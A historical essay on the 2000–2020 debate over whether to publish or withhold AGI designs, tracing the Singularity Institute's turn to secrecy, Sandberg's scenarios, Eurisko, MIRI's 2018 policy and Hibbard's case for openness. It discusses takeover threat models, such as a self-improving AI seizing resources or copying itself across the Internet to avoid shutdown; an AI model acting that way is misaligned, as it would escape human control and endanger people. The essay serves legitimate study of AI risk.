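# The early debate over releasing powerful AI software publicly, 2000 to 2020

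## Who debated the release of AI software, and what release meant

Between about 2000 and 2020, a loose group of programmers, philosophers and computer scientists argued over who should have access to powerful AI software. Many of them expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks a human can, rather than just one, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Nobody had an AGI to release, but people had ideas, partial designs, programs and, towards the end, trained models that might lead to one. They could publish these for anyone to use, keep them within a small circle, or publish some and hold back others. The argument started among enthusiasts e-mailing each other, and by 2019 it was a practical matter for OpenAI, a well-funded laboratory that released its text-generating model GPT-2 in stages.

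### From mailing lists to laboratories

The oldest setting was the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people drawn to cryonics, nanotechnology and other far-reaching technologies. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates its launch to 1991; More, then president of the institute behind the list, wrote in *Re: Nextropians* that it began "in 1991 or 1992". Its subscribers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who turned 21 in 2000. They often discussed the Singularity, their word for the moment when technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, argued about it with the novelist Vernor Vinge, and Yudkowsky joined in.

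The 1999 announcement *LIST: Singularitarians* opened a new mailing list after some subscribers to the Extropians list complained that it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. Yudkowsky then started the SL4 list, short for "Shock Level Four", for ideas he thought were too far from everyday experience for most people to reason about coherently. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates SL4 to "around 2001", but Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* is more reliable because it gives the date of the first e-mail, 6 February 2000. One subscriber's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes long arguments on SL4 over whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, in which Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous.

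In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Because the institute meant to build AI itself, the question of release applied to its own work. In 1999–2000 Yudkowsky had planned for open-source development, in which anyone may read, use, change and pass on the source code, but he later gave up that plan.

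Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became the institute's director of research in 2007, belonged to the same community but wanted AGI to be an ordinary research field with conferences and papers. Goertzel (2007) announced the first AGI conference, AGI-08, on SL4. It met at the University of Memphis in cooperation with AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. Williams (2007) circulated the call for papers, which said that such a meeting seemed necessary because AI researchers had begun by trying to build thinking machines, found this very hard, and turned to narrow tasks. Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, was open source.

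The argument also continued in two more permanent places, a website and an Oxford research institute. Yudkowsky had been writing on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong, a community site on human reasoning that also helped the Singularity Institute recruit. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* recounts that Bostrom used a large private donation to found the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, to study technologies that could change human existence. While there, he wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a long paper on openness in AI. The institute operated until April 2024.

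Machine-learning researchers in universities and companies took up the question late and started from a different position. They were already used to publishing their work, so for them withholding it needed a reason. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI researchers had strong incentives to share at least some code, because sharing brought recognition and let others replicate results. The founding of OpenAI in December 2015 brought the two traditions into the same debate.

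Most of the dates below come from Timelines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | SL4 opens |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| March 2008 | AGI researchers hold their first conference, in Memphis |
| 2008 | OpenCog begins, with a grant from the Singularity Institute |
| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate how suddenly AI will advance |
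| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| December 2015 | OpenAI begins work |
| November 2018 | MIRI announces that it will keep most of its research private by default |
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages |
| December 2020 | MIRI reports slow progress on research directions it began in 2017 |

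### Why a published program worried them

Publishing faulty code usually does a programmer little harm, because someone reports the fault and the next version fixes it. Yudkowsky and those who agreed with him expected a kind of program that might leave no chance to fix a fault after release.

A seed AI, a term that LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits to Yudkowsky, is an AI program meant to start below human level and repeatedly improve its own design. Suppose some programmers ask one to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. At first the program is bad at mathematics, but it can rewrite its own code, and each rewrite leaves it slightly better at the next. If it passes every human mathematician by the end of the week and keeps improving, that is a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky's glossary in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gave the transition "days or hours"; a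 wider sense allows months, provided that the jump is too fast for other people to respond.

What the program does next depends on its goals. More computing power would help with the proof, so it might turn all the matter in the solar system into computer hardware and exterminate humanity in the process. A Friendly AI, the Singularity Institute's name for an AI whose goals stay good for humans as it improves itself, would not do this. Yudkowsky recalled first hearing a version of the story from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Everyone who hears it recognises the ending as unfriendly, and Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to build an AI that fully understood the judgement behind that reaction. He did not tell the story to show that disaster was certain.

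Yudkowsky thought there might be only one chance to get Friendly AI right. He wrote that a forecaster would assume somebody can always pull the plug on the first version, but a designer had to assume the opposite and make no irrecoverable error before the program became smarter than people. He compared this to engineering a toll bridge, where a cautious engineer plans for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Even in a world of many AIs, the cautious assumption was that a single unfriendly one, possibly among millions, could severely damage humanity. These assumptions were partly a rule for design, but Yudkowsky also said he considered an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely outcome.

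Even an unfinished program could not be assumed safe. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to SL4, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that he knew how to build many things that ought to be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but did not know which of them were necessary. He therefore could not promise that nothing would happen before the last piece was in place. The message was about the order of work within a project and did not mention publication. But if developers cannot tell how close their unfinished program is to takeoff, they also cannot tell how much of it is safe to release publicly.

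Once strangers have copied a program, its author can no longer withdraw it, and its safety depends on the least careful person who runs it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrated this with two invented researchers. Dr. Good works out the principles of AI and publishes them, but waits to build anything until the safety work is done. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs them. He would always be faster than Dr. Good because he skips the testing. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a head start, but publishing his work eliminates that lead. Krakovna added that a released AGI might be hard to shut down or to stop from copying itself across the Internet.

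These arguments concerned a machine that did not exist, and no experiment had shown a hard takeoff, in which a program climbs from below human ability to far above it. The case for treating AI code differently from other code is much weaker for readers who doubt that this would happen, while those who accept it have reason to think that even a small chance of a bad release outweighs the usual benefits of sharing.

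### What there was to release

The ways of releasing AI software differ a good deal in what they give outsiders, though people in the debate often spoke of "releasing AI" as though it were one act.

| What the owner releases | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|
| An idea | Head in a promising direction, but do all the design and building alone |
| A paper | Follow the method and try to rebuild the system, often without the small settings that made it work |
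| Source code | Read, run and alter the program; if the program learns, the stranger must still supply data and computing power |
| Training data | Train another model on the same examples, or check what the original model learned from |
| Model weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) | Run the finished model without paying to train it, and train it further for other purposes |
| Access to a running system | Send requests and receive answers, for as long as the owner allows |

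Access is the only item in the table that the owner can withdraw after release. A company that runs the model on its own computers can refuse a customer, limit what the model will do, or switch it off. The owner loses control of anything else in the table once someone else has a copy.

Krakovna was one of the writers who insisted on such distinctions. She judged papers and data more useful to research than code, and less dangerous because readers cannot easily reconstruct a program from them. Even with the paper, researchers often struggled to reproduce a neural network's results, which depended heavily on fine-tuned settings and the type of computer. She also suggested splitting the code, so that developers could publish the objective function, which specifies the system's goal, and withhold the optimisation code that achieves it. The public could then check the aims of an AGI without being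 able to run one. This assumes that the two parts separate cleanly and that outsiders can predict the system's behaviour from its objective function, and neither is obvious. Her categories also included strategic information, such as a developer's goals, forecasts and the membership of its ethics board. Her essay, which dates from only three years before GPT-2, does not mention model weights or access to a running system.

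For most of the period, the argument was about source code, because of how the early participants expected to build AI. Yudkowsky's 2001 milestones begin with programmers writing concepts into the machine by hand, such as a symbol for "three billiard balls". The programmers would later delete the symbol to see whether the system could form it again unaided. In the summer of 2001, the Singularity Institute also launched Flare, a programming language to help with this work, but it cancelled the project in 2003. The knowledge in such a system is in the code, so anyone who has the code has nearly the whole system.

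A LessWrong thread, *Let's reimplement Eurisko*, shows the same way of thinking. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko almost entirely from rules of thumb that could modify other rules of thumb, including the ones doing the modifying. That made it one of the few real programs with some resemblance to a seed AI. One participant put Lenat's detailed papers online. Another was glad that the source code remained unpublished and thought that rebuilding the program would not help humanity.

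With neural networks, developers had more reason to guard the weights than the code. The code sets out a network's structure and how it learns, and it can be short. The network's abilities come from its weights, which take a great deal of data and computing to produce. A laboratory can therefore describe a model publicly while withholding its weights, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it described GPT-2 but held back the largest version for some months.

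### Four positions and what divided them

Four positions on release recur through the two decades. The Singularity Institute came to believe that a small group that takes safety seriously should keep its designs private until it knows how to make them safe. Goertzel and other supporters of open source wanted AI developed in public, so that many people could find the faults and nobody could build an AGI in secret. OpenAI's founders spoke of giving AI to everyone, so that no single company or government would hold all the power it brings. Bostrom, Krakovna and later the people who worked on staged release wanted to decide case by case, publishing what helps and holding back what mainly adds danger.

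The case for or against release depended largely on how fast AI would advance. If a modest program could become overwhelmingly powerful in a weekend, the first project to get there would determine the outcome, and publishing the design would let careless people compete. If that took decades, faults would come to light while they were still small, and it would help to have many people looking for them. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2008 without either persuading the other. Hanson doubted that one project could leave the rest of the world behind.

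People also disagreed about whom to trust. The public has to rely on a group it did not choose and cannot inspect if that group withholds its software, and on everybody with a computer if the group releases it. Krakovna found that many people in the AI safety community in 2016 were afraid of one company deciding an AGI's values, while many others were afraid of what the wrong person would do with published code. She thought both extremes were "really bad".

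The debate also covered whether withholding works at all, since other researchers may find the same idea a year later and a secret may leak. Secrecy can also stop people from finishing their own work. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, quoted a plea to Yudkowsky from Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems himself and thought that a lone designer would in practice never finish. Tymes wanted the full notes online, gaps included, so that others could see what was missing. He put the chance at single-digit percentages at best, but he believed that openness could make the difference between a Friendly AI by 2010 and an unfriendly one after 2030. Yudkowsky feared the same outcome but drew the opposite conclusion about publishing the notes. Fifteen years later, Krakovna argued that nobody could easily enforce complete secrecy or complete openness, because outsiders can hardly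 verify how much of its technical work a company shares.

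## The case for withholding: how the Singularity Institute turned from open source to closed development

The Singularity Institute became the best-known advocate of keeping AI designs private, but Yudkowsky first wanted to build a seed AI in the open. In *SITE*, an e-mail of 1 January, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to reach the Singularity through open-source AI development, with a target date of 2010. He dropped the open-source part within about a year, for reasons that had little to do with safety. The argument that publishing code could be catastrophic came later, and by 2018 the institute, renamed MIRI, was applying a version of it to its ideas as well as its code.

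### The open-source plan of 2000

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. He thought AI was the best route to the Singularity, and that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. A seed AI therefore had to be ready by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so in his view anything that sped up AI also made the world safer.

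He did not believe that one team could go that fast, because coding a mind would take a huge amount of original work and a group on its own would spend all its money on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. He therefore wanted volunteers to develop the core of the system, Aicore, as volunteers had developed the operating system Linux. They would supply labour, especially for testing and debugging. They would also supply ideas, a point for which he cited Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an early account of how open-source projects work. He argued that a closed project must pay to carry out each brilliant idea, while a brilliant enough idea in an open project attracts programmers to do the work.

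Yudkowsky did not want to rely on idealism to attract volunteers, so he also planned an industry around Aicore. It would begin as a tool that helped companies write and debug software. A company might add a module for analysing its cash flow, and some of the companies' improvements would be added to the shared core. He compared the core to the protocols beneath the World Wide Web, which small teams designed and the rest of the world filled with content. A full-scale seed AI project would later use what the industry had learned.

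Yudkowsky's evidence that this could work was Eurisko, Lenat's program of self-modifying rules of thumb. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* that his earlier program, AM, had apparently failed because it could not discover powerful new rules of thumb for the new fields it uncovered, so he made rules of thumb another field for Eurisko to explore. According to LessWrong's entry on Eurisko, by Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox, it won a wargame tournament and won again the next year, although the organisers had changed the rules a week beforehand. The organisers told Lenat that they would cancel the competition if he entered a third time. Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI. If its source code were available, he wrote, "there'd be a thousand programmers playing with it right now".

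He had little fear of what those thousand programmers might do. He worried that other people might rush out "crippleware", or inferior versions, of Flare, the programming language he was designing, but crippleware AIs did not worry him. He thought that anyone able to build part of Aicore without his help, no matter what he posted on the Web, would be bright enough "to do their own navigation", meaning to work out which actions lead to a good future.

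He did plan for a threat from government. If legislators restricted AI research, he wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or China, with copies of its materials already stored in several countries. In the worst case it could go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting their code under encryption. Code that exists in many copies is hard to ban, and in 2000 that counted as an advantage.

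### Practical reasons for closing the project

The founding of the institute in July 2000 made much of the plan obsolete. In a note added afterwards, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute did not currently plan to use open-source development, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He changed the plan because he now thought he understood the problem better and might need fewer resources than he had supposed. He still considered the open-source strategy a valid fallback if the problem proved harder than expected.

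A year later, a mailing-list subscriber who wrote as "Reason" asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers collaborate on open-source programs, and whether ten or twenty part-time programmers could damage the mission. Yudkowsky replied on 12 July 2001 that he had once planned to use open source, but had learned from reading Raymond that general AI was the wrong kind of project for it. He argued that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, and noted that Linux was not the first program of its type. He added that an open-source project is hard to start without running code that does something impressive, and an AI might need an enormous amount of code before it did anything at all. Open source also suits people who work in loose coordination, he wrote, while an AI would probably need a tightly knit team, especially at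 the beginning.

All of these reasons concern whether volunteers would finish the job, rather than the danger if they did. Yudkowsky even expected to open-source at least one of the tools. He was certainly thinking about safety that year, so danger may have mattered more to him than this message suggests. But Reason had asked directly about damage to the mission, and Yudkowsky's answer was about project management.

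### How danger became the reason

Early on, when a fellow subscriber, Billy Brown, told Yudkowsky that creating a self-enhancing AI was extremely dangerous, Yudkowsky replied that someone would do it eventually, especially if the source code of a crippled version was going around. The questions for safety, he said, were when and who. He then asked whether Brown really trusted humans more than AIs, and said that he would trust an AI over any human.

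MIRI wrote in 2024 that it had begun by trying to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, a leak would hardly matter, because whoever started the program would end up with something wiser than themselves. Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong about this, and MIRI dates its change of focus to around 2003.

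In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias that his thinking had changed in late 2002. He had realised that nature could still kill him even if he did everything he was supposed to do. He had gone six years without really revising his plans, and he now had to admit that he did not yet know how to build the machine he was planning. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company DeepMind, was not persuaded. He argued that a small group working on a harder version of the problem, with fewer permitted methods, was unlikely to finish first, and that if it did not, its caution would not affect the outcome. Yudkowsky, whose own plan in 2000 had been based on a race against time, answered that people who keep watching their rivals and the clock cannot see what solving the problem requires.

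The 2008 account is about his own research and contains little about releasing code, but it undermined his old reason for not worrying about strangers. If a clever program is not automatically a good one, a stranger clever enough to build it could still produce a bad result.

### Sandberg's eight scenarios

On the Extropians list, people were already asking what this meant for source code. In August 2003 the subject line of a thread there changed from "Perl AI Weblog" to "Is this safe/prudent ?". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, replied by sorting the possibilities according to three yes-or-no assumptions: whether an AI can rapidly improve itself, whether that requires a very complex program to begin with (a high threshold) or only the right small seed, and whether the effect on the world will be large or small. Partway through,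 he redefined the last one as the effect people expect, because expectations determine policy.

| Scenario | Rapid self-improvement? | High threshold? | Effect | What happens | What follows for spreading source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Small | AI improves bit by bit and never becomes very smart | Sandberg set this case aside |
| 2 | No | No | Large | Superintelligence is possible, but takes a broad base of research | Set aside |
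| 3 | No | Yes | Small | Progress needs a huge push that is hard to justify | Set aside |
| 4 | No | Yes | Large | Progress needs a huge push, with a large reward | Set aside |
| 5 | Yes | No | Small | Small groups can build the seed, and the world is only shaken up a little | Worth doing, because it speeds development |
| 6 | Yes | No | Large | Small groups can build something that governments would treat like a bioweapon | Worth doing only for someone almost certain that AI will be safe |
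| 7 | Yes | Yes | Small | Amateurs are unlikely to succeed, and few people push for control | Makes little difference, except that experts can criticise the design |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Large | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project race each other or merge into one | Makes little difference, with the same exception |

Sandberg understood Yudkowsky to believe in scenario 6, which Sandberg considered grim. If policymakers came to share that belief, he thought, they would find AI research in cellars as unacceptable as homemade bioweapons, and he wrote, "Expect marines kicking in doors." He reasoned that a developer who thought AI too dangerous should therefore speak up only if he thought such raids were a good idea. A developer who trusted his own ability would do better to work in secret and hope to be first. Sandberg suspected that a number of people had quietly reached the same conclusion,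 and wrote that he would be "seriously worried" if he believed in low thresholds.

Sandberg's scheme also helps to explain why the institute changed course. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project to build, which is a high threshold, and Sandberg listed a popular open-source initiative among the ways to mount a very large effort. When Yudkowsky decided that a small private team might be enough, he moved from scenario 8 towards scenario 6. He no longer needed the thousand programmers, and by the same estimate any one of them might be able to finish the job alone.

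Sandberg probably underrated the effect of sharing in scenarios 7 and 8. He treated the threshold as a fixed property of the problem, but most of it is design work, which someone who downloads a nearly finished program does not have to repeat. His conclusion that sharing source code would matter little is reasonable for early fragments but much less so for a nearly finished program.

### Eurisko again, in 2009

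The person who started the LessWrong thread *Let's reimplement Eurisko* wanted to write an open-source version for anyone to play with. As far as he knew, nobody had ever confirmed Lenat's results. He wondered whether they were a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Yudkowsky was glad that Eurisko's code remained unpublished, though nine years earlier he had imagined a thousand programmers at work on it.

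Yudkowsky now called the project "a road that does not lead to Friendly AI, only to AGI". He argued that the designers of a Friendly AI need a precise theory of the intelligence that is rewriting itself, whereas Eurisko changed itself by throwing together whatever worked. He considered Eurisko a first step on a path that ended in "shattered planets", though he did not claim that it had itself gone far enough to be dangerous. He did not know how many steps there were, so he thought anything even marginally more impressive than all previous attempts had a noticeable chance of going wrong. Another participant argued that progress towards AGI without matching progress towards Friendly AI made things worse even if AGI was a century away.

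Several readers thought this far-fetched. One cited a 2005 paper in which leading researchers tested their learning algorithm on a simulated monkey in a playroom five squares by five. This reader doubted that the monkey would take over the world any time soon. Another called the policy "security by obscurity", a derogatory term in computer security for relying on a secret design. He thought secrecy made it more likely that a rogue would outsmart mainstream researchers, who should be as well informed as the rogue so that they could build countermeasures. A third feared that belief in unfriendly AI would itself do the damage, by scaring the best minds away from the advanced software that civilisation needed to survive. Someone also suggested that Yudkowsky write up the theory he preferred, so that bright young people would work on that instead.

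Eurisko gives some evidence on what withholding code achieves. Lenat had published detailed papers, but after half an hour with them the thread's author could not work out the program's main loop, and he concluded that rebuilding it would be "a big creative endeavor". Withholding the code seems to have made a real difference even though the method was published, unless people had little interest in rebuilding it.

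The code itself turned up in November 2023, three months after Lenat's death. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how he or she found it in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's old AI laboratory, by searching for file names from Lenat's thesis. Lenat had written there that readers who wanted to "steal AM" should take all four files.

By then much stronger programs were in everyday use, so the discovery cannot show what would have happened had the code been available in 2000. A better reason to doubt both the early hope and the later fear is that Eurisko needed people to enter many new concepts and starting rules for each field it worked in. Altair and colleagues report that this limitation led Lenat to turn to Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge.

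### The argument in its mature form

By 2010 the pieces of the argument were in place on LessWrong. It can be set out as follows:

1. A working AGI design is easier to copy than to make safe.
2. Anyone who has the source code can remove or change the part that keeps the program safe.
3. Takeoff is fast enough that a single careless user can do harm that nobody else can undo.
4. If many people have the code, at least one of them will be careless.
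5. Therefore a group with a working design should not publish it, even if its own version is safe.

The second premise makes the conclusion stronger, because waiting until the safety work is done, as Scott Alexander's Dr. Good did, is not enough if the next user can delete that work.

One LessWrong commenter who made this case in 2010 would have let trustworthy people study the code without being able to take it away, though he warned that even admitting the code existed would attract spies. His opponent saw open source as a way to stop any one organisation from pulling far ahead. If the makers of an open program abuse their users, the users can leave and make their own version. The first commenter replied that this helps people who need better software for themselves, but does nothing about somebody else's dangerous program. The opponent disagreed, since people with good AI of their own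 could build better defences.

The first commenter then named four conditions that would all have to hold for openness to protect anyone, and gave his probability for each. There must be no sudden AI takeoff (0.4). Sharing must be enforced well enough that no bad organisation adds secret improvements to the public code (0.2). Competing AIs must stay in a stable balance of power throughout their development (0.05). And it must be impossible to make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable (0.5). The product of these probabilities is 0.002, or one chance in 500. The figures are guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if the conditions are independent. They are not, because a stable balance is much easier to imagine without a sudden takeoff. Still, much of the case depended on the balance of power, the condition he thought least likely to hold.

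None of the five steps gives the public a reason to trust the group that keeps the code. One supporter of the institute said that he had received private assurances of its good intentions and that nobody could hope for better. A critic answered that publishing code under a permissive licence was the traditional way to show that you would not take the results for yourself. Another said that Gollum had given Frodo private assurances too, which led someone to ask whether Frodo should have made copies of the Ring for all of Middle-earth. Goertzel and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard took the worry about unaccountable developers more seriously, and both favoured open development.

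### MIRI stops publishing by default

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) extended withholding from code to research in general. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was by then working on alignment, the newer name for the problem of making an advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend. It had no AGI to withhold, but Soares was worried about where its ideas might lead.

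Soares explained this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces a single number with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If its discoveries were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. A theory of alignment might likewise help people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. Soares did not think he could tell in advance which kind of discovery he had, so he favoured delay, potentially a very long one. He granted that the worry mattered less if AGI was close, since new theory would then have little time to influence how people built it, but he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

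He also thought that secrecy would speed up the work. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and judge its risks only before releasing it more widely. The evidence that secrecy helped was the researchers' own reports of feeling freer, which do not establish whether they had better ideas.

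Soares also did not believe that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's current work to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Machine-learning researchers were not using the theories that MIRI had already published, such as logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that the group had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. The claim that outsiders would miss little is in some tension with the claim that publishing could be dangerous, because work too obscure to help other safety researchers is also unlikely to help a reckless developer. The two claims are compatible only if the danger lies well in the future,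 and Soares was thinking of ideas that might follow five or ten years after a discovery.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, to get useful criticism from outside, and to raise money from donors who could not see what they were paying for. Other researchers would lose insights that might have sped up their work, and secrecy would cause social problems and extra administrative work. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy earlier, and it could do so now partly because it was less short of money.

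Secrecy made it harder for donors to judge MIRI's work. One reviewer, who assessed AI safety organisations every year to help people decide where to give, agreed with MIRI that openness in building AGI was probably harmful, but he could not see how to fund a group on its word that it was doing good. An organisation might publish nothing because its work was dangerous, because it had failed to produce anything, or because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. Talented people had wasted years working in isolation before. A researcher whom MIRI funded thought it fair to judge such groups only by their public output, and said that he published the vast majority of his own work.

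The fear about money proved largely unfounded, at least for a while. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists about $6.4 million in support received that year, roughly two-thirds of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. But Soares reported that the non-public work he had been most excited about, an attempt to find new foundations for AI that did not depend on current machine-learning methods, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

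Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's new policy useful "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences. The policy has produced little such data. Some of the costs that Soares predicted, such as missing outside criticism, could have contributed to the failure, but the difficulty of the problem would explain it equally well. MIRI's 2020 account gave the aims of the abandoned work without its technical details, so researchers elsewhere could not check where it had gone wrong.

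## The case for open source: Hibbard, Goertzel and OpenCog

Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and thought it safer to develop them in public. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, mainly feared the people who would own such machines. Goertzel wanted to build one himself, and in 2008 he launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, with money from the Singularity Institute, whose founder had by then given up open source.

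### Hibbard's argument in 2008

In *Open Source AI*, a paper for the first AGI conference in 2008, Hibbard predicted that superintelligent machines would do every job better than humans. Under existing laws, this would make the machines' owners very rich and leave everyone else without work. People would also use technology to extend their brains, so their intelligence would depend on what they could afford, and the least intelligent would no longer be able to follow political debate. Hibbard thought stopping a small group from using AI to rule everyone else was as important as protecting humanity from AI itself, the threat writers usually described.

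Hibbard based his case for openness on the idea of an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others, as an elected official does for voters. Agents may serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard regarded AI designers, and the officials and executives who control their budgets, as agents of all humanity, "whether they like it or not", because their decisions would affect everybody. He wanted the law to recognise this and to require transparency, including open-source design.

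Publishing a design gives the public less than this comparison suggests. Readers can study the code, but they cannot tell from it whether the developers are running the same program or what they are using it for.

Hibbard also wanted as many people as possible to look for mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly however much it changed itself. Shane Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky answered that he only needed to prove that its intentions would stay good. Hibbard thought a proof about intentions would also have to cover what the AI could achieve in the physical world, because it has to carry out its intentions there.

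Yudkowsky's distinction is real, since a person can sincerely intend to keep a promise and still fail. But Hibbard's case for openness holds even if he was wrong about this. If a proof is impossible, having many people examine the software is the next best protection. Any proof may also contain an error, and mathematicians find such errors by publishing their proofs. Somebody also has to check that the actual program meets the proof's assumptions.

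Hibbard's last argument was political. He thought citizens would have to change the law before AI developers answered to the public, and he expected a bitter debate. Open designs would reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. He found the Singularity Institute's position "puzzling". The institute held that AI must obey strict constraints, but its leader had expressed contempt for politics, and Hibbard could not see who besides governments would enforce the constraints. He asked whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments had time to react.

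Hibbard's evidence that openness encourages cooperation came from his own programs. In 1989 he released Vis5D, which he called the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation. Its users were generous and never had a flame war, whereas people using a proprietary system in his department distrusted each other. He acknowledged that this was anecdotal. A LessWrong commenter later argued that companies that make open software may behave better because those inclined to abuse their users do not open their code. The same point applies to Hibbard's evidence.

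### Malicious users and the comparison with weapons

Hibbard accepted that open source might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He answered that well-meaning and competent people should build better AIs, which should then prevent the harmful ones. He thought a liberal democracy would probably build such AIs first, and he wanted a broad public movement to make sure its government used them for everyone's benefit.

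Hibbard thought there would be plenty of time for this. People would first get to know machines below human level, such as talking software and household robots, and begin to argue about what was coming. Even after an AI reached human level, he thought years or decades might pass before any explosive increase in intelligence, because a brain has to learn intelligent behaviour by interacting with the world. Democratic governments, with far more resources than anyone else, would use that time to win the race with an open-source design.

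Programmers can copy a trained program, whereas every child has to start again, and this weakens the point about learning. Another problem is that if everybody has the same design, governments would win the race because they have more computers and staff. The public would then have to keep control of a government that owns the most powerful AI in the world. Hibbard relied on democratic politics for that, and thought openness would help.

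Hibbard thought nuclear and biological weapons were poor analogies for AI, so the apparent benefit to humanity of keeping their details secret did not justify keeping AI secret. Such weapons are useful only for killing, and an elite that used them would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy, so it has reasons for restraint. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would become more powerful. It could also use AI to stop others from developing AI, which is much less true of the weapons.

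This is a good reason not to trust a small group with a secret AI, but it does not show that giving strangers the design is safe. If the first owner of an advanced AI can prevent everyone else from building one, it matters a great deal who finishes first, and publication increases the number of people who might be first.

### The exchange of 2003

Hibbard had quarrelled with the institute (SIAI) five years earlier, when he was calling for regulation. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 9 May 2003), he objected to the institute's claim that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to make AI friendly. "History vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals," he wrote. He added that the researchers would not be in charge anyway, because the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five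 billion dollars. The corporations and governments that owned the computers would give the AIs their own values, such as profit or military power.

He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules. He did not propose open source, and he listed public-domain research among the ways wealthy organisations would obtain other people's breakthroughs. His argument implies that publishing a design would not be enough to protect the public from these organisations.

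Yudkowsky replied within a day. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represented the whole species. In his view, people who thought the main question was who gives the AI its orders did not understand the problem, and would lose control of whatever they built. He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people create an AI by brute force, without understanding it.

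Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. One was that everyone's AI would improve at roughly the same rate, with no hard takeoff. Another was that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. This second disagreement matters for open source too, because publishing a design helps only if some of its readers can tell whether it is dangerous. Yudkowsky granted that he might "write it off as ordinary politics" if AI did develop as Hibbard expected.

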